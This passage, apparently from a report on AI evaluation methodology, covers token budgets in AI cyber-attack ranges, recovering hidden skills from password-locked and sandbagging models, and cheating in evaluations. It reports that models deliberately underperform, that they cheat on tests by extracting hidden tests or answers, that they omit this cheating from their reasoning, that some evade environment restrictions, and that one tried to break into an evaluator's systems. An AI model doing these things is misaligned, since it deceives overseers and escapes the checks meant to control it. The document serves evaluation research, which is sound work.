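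Leaked answers may account for part of the 95%, since the agent sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. But GPT-4o had the same training data in both designs, so leaks can't easily explain the improvement.

### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI has its own suite of 96 short capture-the-flag tasks, some of them much harder. Each one tests a skill such as reverse engineering or cryptography in a self-contained system. AISI uses 70 of the tasks for comparisons over time. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and 8 require more than ten years' experience.

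Real attacks require many such skills in sequence, so AISI also builds ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, mostly in order, to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the range, gives 14 hours, so the estimate is rough. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

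### Results with up to 50 million tokens on short tasks

AISI's usual limit on the short tasks is 2.5 million tokens. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described runs of up to 50 million tokens, which used compaction to keep going. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million let agents solve an additional 8% or so of the tasks. That is about six tasks if the figure refers to the 71 tasks whose data McFadyen and colleagues later reused.

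The security company Irregular ran a similar experiment on its own tasks, with up to 1,000 turns per attempt. Together, the two teams concluded that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow.

Success on AISI's tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. This increase in the limit is about 4.6 doublings, each worth about 5.4 points. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt, but doubling from 50 million would take 50 million extra for the same gain.

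McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on these tasks and found that every model's cumulative success curve was still rising at 50 million tokens. They estimated that a task of average difficulty was 49 percentage points more likely to be within reach of the newest model than of the oldest. On tasks within their reach, the newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens.

However, AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An attacker can use an older model for the tasks it does better, so the newest model's score alone may understate what an attacker could do.

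### Completing The Last Ones

Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the ranges. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The 59% appears to be a relative gain, since AISI later reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, about six more than it did with 10 million.

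None of those seven models finished the range. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* announced the first completions, by a new Anthropic model. These are the published counts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
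| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |

The counts for the later Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also reports that the later Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The Kimi result is from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

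Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 10 is about 7% to 65%, and for 6 out of 10 it is 26% to 88%. AISI has also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so an evaluator should check that each success is genuine.

No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set a limit of 10 million tokens would therefore have reported zero completions for every model in the table.

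The range is becoming too easy for the best models. In a joint test with AISI in July, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. Harder tests still leave room to measure progress. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

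### Human time and tokens

Tasks that take people longer generally also take agents more tokens. AISI looked at 78 of its short cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. The results fit a power law,

tokens needed ≈ a × hᵇ,

where h is the human time in hours, a is the number of tokens for a one-hour task, and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. With b = 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With b = 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

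Suppose a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens. The formula then gives these requirements:

| Human time | Tokens needed if b = 1 | Tokens needed if b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 2 hours | 2 million | 1.6 million |
| 8 hours | 8 million | 4.3 million |
| 20 hours | 20 million | 8.1 million |

With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, an agent could finish the two shorter tasks but not the two longer ones, even if it had all the necessary skills. A fixed limit therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first, and the resulting graph of success against task length looks the same as the graph for a model that can't handle long tasks.

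For each task, AISI used the successful run that took the fewest tokens, so the pattern probably comes from the amount of work involved and not just from wasted tokens. A typical run needs more tokens than these runs did. These runs may also understate how many tokens long tasks need, because the data leave out any success that would have taken more tokens than the limit allowed.

AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and week-long work takes billions. These numbers rise faster with task length than AISI's own formula predicts. If an hour-long task takes 5 million tokens, then even with b = 1 a 40-hour week takes only 200 million. At that rate, a billion tokens would correspond to 200 hours, or five working weeks. This estimate fits a result AISI cites from Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, where a recent model used up to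 1 billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks.

The relation holds only on average, and individual tasks can vary widely. AISI reports that, within 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six short-suite tasks that take people eight hours or more.

### From token limits to time horizons

To estimate a model's 80% time horizon at a given token limit, AISI counts a run as a success only if the agent found the flag within that limit. It then fits a curve to the results, much as METR does. If an agent usually needs 6 million tokens for an eight-hour task, its runs on that task will usually count as failures at a limit of 2.5 million and as successes at 50 million. The estimated horizon is therefore longer at the higher limit, even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

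AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's estimated time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

That is a sevenfold increase from 20 times as many tokens. If the token limit were the only obstacle, the power law would give at least a twentyfold increase. So agents must also be failing longer tasks for other reasons, such as missing skills or mistakes they can't recover from.

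The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. The 2-hour figure is also puzzling, because Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more at the same token limit. It must reflect failures on shorter tasks, or the smoothing from fitting one trend through several models. The direction of the change is much better supported than either number.

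The limit also affects how fast models appear to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February 2026, it had estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months at the lower limit. If a trend with that doubling time became 60% steeper, horizons would double about every 2.9 months. Over a year, they would grow by a factor of 17 instead of 6. (This is only an illustration, since the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.)

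AISI knows that its standard limit understates what models can do. It kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones, and because the newest models succeed so often without the limit that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. But the limit still biases the trend, because it lowers the measured capability of newer models more. Someone using that trend to estimate when AI will manage a week-long attack would probably predict too late a date.

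### Would a real attacker spend this much?

Scores at limits of 50 or 100 million tokens are probably relevant to real attackers, because the measured costs are low enough that someone could spend that many tokens on one target. At the 50 million limit, AISI paid an average of about $10 per run and always less than $60. Most of Irregular's 1,000-turn runs cost up to $20, though a few of its hardest challenges came close to $100.

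Attempts at The Last Ones cost more. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At $100 an hour, 20 hours of a human expert's work would cost $2,000, enough for 23 such runs. Opus 4.6 never completed the range, and the models that did may be more expensive, but their runs would have to cost many times as much before a criminal group couldn't realistically afford them.

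Some models are far cheaper. AISI estimates that the same number of tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far through the range as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both of these cheaper models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and their developers can't ban malicious users or watch for misuse. Kimi K3, which completed the range once, is also open-weight.

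Prices are also falling quickly. In a MIRI fellowship project, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one general index of AI capability has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year. The estimate is very uncertain, and Ruiloba Portilla also cites an Epoch AI analysis in which prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Even at the slowest rate, an $85 run would cost less than $10 a year later.

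Attackers' resources also vary widely, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose a single token budget. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low budgets show what those with less money could. Folkerts and colleagues stress that the person running the agent needs no particular technical sophistication to get the gains from using 100 million tokens.

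### Defences, and the role of the scaffold

The objection applies more strongly to the target than to the budget. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

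This matters most at high token limits. Extra tokens let an agent try more approaches after its first ones fail, but on a monitored network each failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice. An agent that needs 80 million tokens might be shut out long before it finishes, whereas one that succeeds quickly might not. The gain from a larger limit could therefore be smaller on a defended network. In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations probably need active defenders now, even though these make tests more complex and expensive.

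AISI also can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Its long runs relied on compaction, so the results show what a model can do with many tokens and this way of managing context. Newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which AISI takes as a sign that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model. But newer models might be better at writing summaries or working from them, and could gain less if context were managed differently.

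Compaction could also be holding agents back, since a summary can omit a password that the agent needs later. When an agent gets stuck partway through The Last Ones, AISI can't tell from the step count whether the agent lacks the cyber skill for the next step, has failed to keep a long plan going, or has lost a password through compaction.

### How large a limit is large enough

AISI hopes to define minimum informative budgets, by checking whether a model's reach (the share of tasks it can solve more than once) has stopped rising as the limit increases. Suppose a model's results on 70 tasks look like this (the numbers are invented):

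| Token limit | Tasks within reach |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 38 |
| 10 million | 47 |
| 50 million | 53 |
| 100 million | 53 |

Of the limits tested, 50 million tokens is the smallest that shows the model's full capability in this setup. Failing one of the remaining tasks at 50 million is much better evidence that the model can't do it, at least with this scaffold, than failing at 10 million, which could easily be due to the limit.

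The evaluator had to pay for runs at 100 million tokens to learn that 50 million was enough. That result applies only to this model and these tasks. A newer model might keep improving up to 200 million tokens, in which case an evaluator who reused the old limit would again underestimate its capability.

A score that stays flat as the token limit rises can also be misleading. If an evaluator had tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones with 5, 10 and 20 million tokens and counted only full completions, the score would have been zero each time, although the model could complete the range with a larger budget. Counting completed steps reduces this risk because it measures partial progress.

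Even a real plateau has more than one possible cause. McFadyen and colleagues found that the performance of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones before 100 million tokens. Sonnet seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the range, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps and had little room to improve.

On AISI's short tasks, no model's performance had levelled off by 50 million tokens, so any minimum informative budget for these tasks must be higher. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. The steady gain per doubling of the token budget should help predict average scores on a large set of tasks, but using it to predict completions of a single range would be risky. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough.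 This can save money on repeated runs, but it doesn't show whether each run had enough tokens.

If the curve is still rising at the highest limit an evaluator can afford, the evaluator should state what the runs cost and which attackers could afford the same. For short tasks, that limit can be high. At AISI's average of $10 per run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

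## Testing elicitation methods on models with known hidden skills

Even with a generous token budget, an agent can fail a task that its model has the skill to do. How much the failure shows depends on how reliably the elicitation method brings out skills that exist. Let p be the evaluator's initial estimate of the probability that the model has the skill, and r the chance that the method would reveal it. After the evaluator finds nothing, the probability becomes

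p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

Starting from 50%, a method that reveals 90% of existing skills lowers the probability to 9%. A method that reveals only 30% of them lowers it to 41%. (The formula assumes that the method never produces a skill the model lacked, which isn't always true of fine-tuning.)

It is hard to measure r on an ordinary model, because nobody knows which skills it has. Researchers therefore build test models that have a skill but show it only when a password appears in the prompt. They know how well such a model does with the password, so they can score an elicitation method by how much of the gap it closes without it:

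recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, a method that raises its score to 60% has recovered 80% of the hidden performance.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the idea. They trained open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well with the password and at the level of a much weaker model without it. Then they tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning on demonstrations of each task. These were the results with good demonstrations:

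| Task | Problems | What fine-tuning recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Most of the hidden performance, often from one demonstration |
| Mathematics with written reasoning | 12,500 | Most of it, often from one demonstration |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Much of it from a few demonstrations, but never all |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Most of it, from a few hundred demonstrations |

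Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because each answer carries little information. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits. A worked solution carries much more and is harder to memorise.

Training on one kind of problem often unlocked hidden skills on others, even when each kind had its own password. Results on multiple-choice questions, however, varied by subject.

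The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. Locked models fine-tuned on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but scored lower than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. An evaluation can underestimate a model's skill if the demonstrations used for fine-tuning come from a less skilled source.

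Evaluators without good demonstrations can use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a correct answer. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers per round, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining errors. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the model produced too few correct answers to learn from. A model that is right once in 20 attempts produces about 32 correct answers per round, but one that is right once in 10,000 produces none in 94% of rounds. Long agent tasks are likely to have the same problem, since an agent may have to get dozens of steps right before it receives any reward.

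### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Greenblatt and colleagues didn't compare fine-tuning with prompting, and they consider their models a poor test of prompting because they made no special effort to have the models resist it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with activation steering, which directly changes the numbers (activations) a model computes as it processes text. The researchers used password-locked models and a new "circuit-broken" type, which they designed to make elicitation harder.

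| Method | Multiple-choice questions, both types of model | Code generation, circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Recovered the skill | Failed |
| Activation steering | Failed | Failed |
| Fine-tuning | Recovered the skill | Recovered the skill |

Combining methods generally helped, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

The code result is more relevant to agents because a long agent run, like a working program, requires hundreds of consistent choices in a row. On a multiple-choice question, a prompt only has to affect one choice, so an evaluator who validated a prompting method on such questions could easily overestimate how well it would work on a hacking task.

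Steering may also have failed because of the form it took. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried a different form. The usual method adds a fixed amount to the activations. Theirs sets them to a target value along one direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + t\*v,

where h is the list of activations at one layer, v is a direction of length 1 that separates locked from unlocked behaviour, and t\* is the position along v when the model is unlocked. In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked one 68. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way between them, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. A push that stopped at zero would have covered only 29% of the distance. Adding too little would therefore look like a complete failure of steering, although a larger change along the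 same direction would have worked.

On multiple-choice questions, this method recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, compared with 90–103% for fine-tuning. It recovered 99% and 94% in two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only 44% in a third. On code, it recovered 92–105% in three models specialised for programming and 39% in a general-purpose model.

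The method relies on the password, which an evaluator who suspects a hidden skill wouldn't have. Le and colleagues found v and t\* by recording the model's activations with and without the password, and two to five pairs of recordings were enough. When they didn't use the password at all, they recovered only about 28%.

Le and colleagues' results for circuit-broken models are less encouraging. On their own reconstruction, no method, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. On the original model, steering seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at the choice of letter, but this fell to 35% when the model had to write coherent text. The failure of fine-tuning conflicts with *The Elicitation Game*, but Le and colleagues report it only for their reconstruction, which may have been harder to unlock. Still, evaluators can't assume that fine-tuning always works.

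### Revealing a skill or teaching it

If a model's score rises after fine-tuning, the model may already have had the skill, or the training may have taught it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the score alone can't show which happened. It defines elicitation as making the model more reliable at things it could already reach, and creation as expanding what it can reach.

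Whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it matters when an attacker can only send prompts, because that attacker can't use a skill the evaluator taught the model. It also matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model was holding back. It doesn't matter if a criminal group could do the same fine-tuning with the same data, because the model is equally dangerous either way.

The amount of training needed can help show whether a model already had a skill or learned it during training. *Bits That Count* finds that when a model already has the underlying skill, a few bits of information, often from one example, can unlock a large share of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. Such small changes could hardly contain a whole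 new programming skill, though they could contain the answer to a narrow task.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how such tests can go wrong. In an exercise run by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, a testing team received five models, two of which another team had trained to underperform on some tasks. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task brought both of those models to at least the level they reached when not underperforming. But it also raised the scores of some honest models, one of which gained 10 percentage points on hard science questions. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after training, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

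In the clearest case, the password raised one underperforming model's score on InterCode-CTF, the set of high-school hacking tasks, by 13 points. Fine-tuning on one demonstration raised it by 35 points, a recovery of about 270%. At least 22 of those 35 points therefore came from something other than removing the lock. The demonstration may have taught the model something or fixed an ordinary weakness such as clumsy tool use. The team also chose the stage of training that gave the largest gain on the evaluation itself, which would have inflated all of these increases somewhat.

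Two controls help to separate revealing from teaching:

- **Weak demonstrations.** The evaluator trains the model on answers from a source that lacks the skill. Those answers can't teach it, so any improvement beyond that source's level probably comes from the model. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from the weak model they imitated, scores rose slightly on two of four tasks. Some of the unlocking therefore happened because training of any kind disturbed the lock, but this explained only a small part of the gains from good demonstrations.
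- **A model known to lack the skill.** The evaluator gives this model exactly the same training. Suppose the suspect model improves from 30% to 60% and the comparison model from 30% to 40%. Teaching could then account for about 10 points of the suspect model's gain, leaving 20 that it probably already had.

The comparison model needs to be about as good at learning as the suspect one. A much smaller model might learn little from a demonstration that would teach a larger model a lot, and the evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the larger model had been hiding the skill. It is hard to find a comparison for a frontier model, because an equally capable model that certainly lacks the skill may not exist. The test tasks should also differ enough from the demonstration that copying it doesn't help.

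### From locked models to real ones

Locked models are probably easier to unlock than a model that withholds a skill on its own, for several reasons. In most of these experiments, the researchers added the lock to a finished model with fairly brief extra training. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead trained very small models with the lock from the beginning, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples. The researchers had also usually trained the model to perform the hidden behaviour well just before hiding it, which may have made it easier to recover than a skill that a real model might have but has hardly ever used. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with its own reasons to underperform could adapt to attempts at elicitation, which a fixed lock doesn't do.

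Other differences suggest that hidden skills may be easier to find in real models. Hofstätter and colleagues designed their circuit-broken models to resist elicitation, and an ordinary model may have no comparable barrier. A real model might also have to work out when to hold back in its visible reasoning, where evaluators could find evidence of it. Taylor and colleagues found that testers couldn't reliably tell sandbagging models, which deliberately hold back, from honest ones. They therefore recommend that developers train models on the evaluation task to remove any underperformance, without waiting for proof that it exists.

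Le and colleagues tested models somewhat closer to the natural case, which had no password and had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, their method recovered 95–101% of the hidden performance. When the models wrote free text, it failed in three of four valid training runs unless it damaged the writing. This is worrying for agent evaluations, where nearly all model output is free text.

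Tests on password-locked models also provide little information about the gaps described in earlier sections, because the password reveals a skill that the model could show in response to an ordinary prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues stress that their models don't help to estimate what better tools, scaffolds or very large training runs would add. An evaluator whose fine-tuning passes every test on locked models could still measure an ARC-AGI-3 score 36 points lower by using the wrong harness.

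A locked model can show that an elicitation method doesn't work. If a team can't recover a skill it knows the model has, its failure to find one in a new model is weak evidence that the skill is absent. METR's optional check with a locked model relies on this reasoning, and it would be most informative if the team ran the locked model through its whole agent setup, including the context rule and token budget. If the password appears only in an early message, compaction may remove it partway through the run. The unlocked score would then be too low, making the team's elicitation look better than it was.

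### The access evaluators need

Most of these methods require access to more than the version of a model that customers use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, usually inside a scaffold. The other is to fine-tune a model for each dangerous task. The helpful-only model is more convenient because developers can use it to test many capabilities.

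Training a model to stop refusing should remove open refusals like those in AISI's cyber transcripts, but a model can comply with every request and still perform below its ability. When Taylor and colleagues trained their test models this way, refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden performance didn't return and scores on most tasks got worse. Earlier studies had more success with this kind of training, but they often used examples much closer to the evaluation. An evaluator who worries about withheld skills should therefore fine-tune on the task as well.

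Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide the access that outside evaluators might receive into three levels. Each includes everything in the level before it:

| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | Elicitation this allows |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, including a helpful-only version and versions from earlier in training; read its reasoning; switch off safety filters | Prompts, scaffolds and larger token budgets |
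| AL2 | Fine-tune it on their own data; change how it samples text; see the probabilities of its output tokens | Training on demonstrations or on the model's own best answers |
| AL3 | Read and change its activations; fine-tune it with their own training objective | Activation steering and other internal methods |

The reasoning text at AL1 helps an evaluator distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit, but evaluators can fine-tune the model only from AL2. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 corresponds to the minimum that the EU code expects, so a developer could meet that minimum without allowing fine-tuning, the elicitation method that *The Elicitation Game* recommends. They regard AL2 as the current state of the art because AI companies have previously provided fine-tuning on custom data. They also think developers can clearly provide AL2, since it is unlikely to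 pose significant security risks and existing safeguards can probably deal with those that remain. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried AL3 on a closed model.

More access also creates risks. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack, and leaked fine-tuning data could help someone else remove a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators temporary accounts, keeping records of what each evaluator does, and having them work through a controlled interface so that the weights never leave the developer's servers.

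Limited time can restrict evaluators as much as limited access. Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic's 2025 system cards, report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the EU code's 20 business days. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, the testers had 80 person-hours for the stage that allowed fine-tuning, and they never got to train on the hacking tasks. They missed the model that underperformed on those tasks, which training on a single demonstration would probably have exposed.

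Charnock and colleagues also warn that some developers report only results with safeguards applied, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. A low score in a system card is therefore hard to interpret unless the card specifies which version of the model was tested, whether the evaluators fine-tuned it, and how good their demonstrations were. The evaluators could also report how much hidden performance their method recovered from a locked model, which would give readers a rough estimate of r.

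## Scores that come out too high: cheating, selection and leaked answers

Better tools, larger budgets and more attempts help reveal what a model can do, but they can also let an agent score well without the skill the task is meant to measure. CAISI points out that the ability to run code, which most agents need, gives them many new ways to reach unintended solutions. Evaluators can also inflate a score by trying several setups and reporting the luckiest result. Agents sometimes get answers from the model's training data or a web page instead of solving the task.

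### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used software tasks and the ReAct scaffold. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with that scaffold. The 50% time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
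|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR says a model cheats when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the task's wording affect how often a model cheats.

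METR finds these runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to rescore. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs and reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures, fewer than 4% of the runs, lowered the time horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes. The same monitor had caught 95% of known cheating by other models, but it could still miss a new method.

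A few runs can matter this much because cheating is common on long tasks, and results on those tasks largely determine a long time horizon. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a secondhand summary of a METR report, reports that at least 16% of successful runs involved cheating on tasks that take people eight hours or more.

### Why discarding runs changes the sample

Discarding the runs with cheating changes what the test measures. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a 12-hour task. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 40% if the evaluator discards those runs.

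Without the shortcut, the agent would have succeeded in two to seven of the ten attempts. The 40% figure is right only if the agent was equally likely to cheat whether or not it could have solved the task honestly. If it cheats mainly when it gets stuck, most of the five discarded runs would have failed, and the true rate is closer to 20%.

If every run on a task involves cheating, discarding those runs removes the whole task. The suite METR used for Sol has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), so losing a few has a large effect. Discarding Sol's cheating runs left no data on several informative long tasks, so the fitted curve depended more on shorter tasks and METR had to extend it further beyond the data.

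Small changes in that curve have large effects on the horizon. Suppose the chance of success on a task that takes a person h hours is

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ h)).

The model has a 50% chance of success when a = b × log₂ h, so its time horizon is 2^(a/b) hours. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the model succeeds on 62% of eight-hour tasks and has a horizon of 16 hours. With b = 0.3, it succeeds on 75% of eight-hour tasks and has a horizon of about 102 hours. A handful of runs could produce that difference of 13 percentage points at eight hours, yet it multiplies the horizon by about six. This helps explain how the interval for Sol could reach 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

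METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Two of them are far above 16 hours, the most this suite can measure reliably. The 11.3-hour figure is below 16 hours, but its interval extends well above it. That figure isn't a strict lower bound either. Counting cheating as failure lowers the estimate if Sol could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on, but any cheating METR missed raises it.

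METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement is reasonable, but the trend would not help identify a model that had departed from it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

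More long tasks would make the measurement less fragile. In November 2026, METR released an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. An agent can't pass a task like that by finding hidden tests, but people have to spend time judging the work.

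### Cheating in cyber evaluations

Sol's rate was unusual, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber runs. How often models tried didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and as far as it knows, cheating hasn't inflated any published results.

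The models' own accounts did little to reveal these attempts. When AISI asked the models about their actions, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Differences in how often models cheat can also distort comparisons between them. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the chance of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Those numbers may not carry over to other tests, but if an evaluator misses the same share of cheating in every model, the scores of the models that cheat most will be inflated the most. Models also cheat in different ways. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests,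 GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet, while Claude models more often got around the restrictions on their own environment. A monitor developed on one company's models might therefore do worse on another's.

Some cheating is itself evidence of a dangerous capability. AISI once accidentally made a cyber task impossible by misconfiguring it. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI thinks the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. Scoring the run as an ordinary failure would leave out the break-in attempt, which was its most important result.

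CAISI found a less dramatic example in its version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a specific known flaw in a server's software. GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that used the flaw to trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding. CAISI estimates that at least 4.8% of its logs on this benchmark contain a success of this kind. An attacker who only wants to take a website offline may not care which method works, but flooding a server doesn't show that the model can exploit the flaw. Evaluators should count such a run as a failure at the intended task and record separately what the model did achieve.

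### Choosing the luckiest setup

Even if no agent cheats, evaluators can overestimate a model by testing several setups and reporting the best score. Suppose they run five scaffolds once each on 50 independent tasks, and every scaffold has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071,

or about 7 percentage points. Some scaffolds will get lucky and others won't. If their errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true rate. The best scaffold will therefore appear to score about 58%, although it is no better than the others.

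The bias grows with the number of setups and shrinks with the number of tasks. These are the expected best scores when every setup has a true rate of 50%:

| Setups tried | Scored on 50 tasks | Scored on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 52% |
| 5 | 58% | 54% |
| 20 | 63% | 57% |
| 100 | 68% | 59% |

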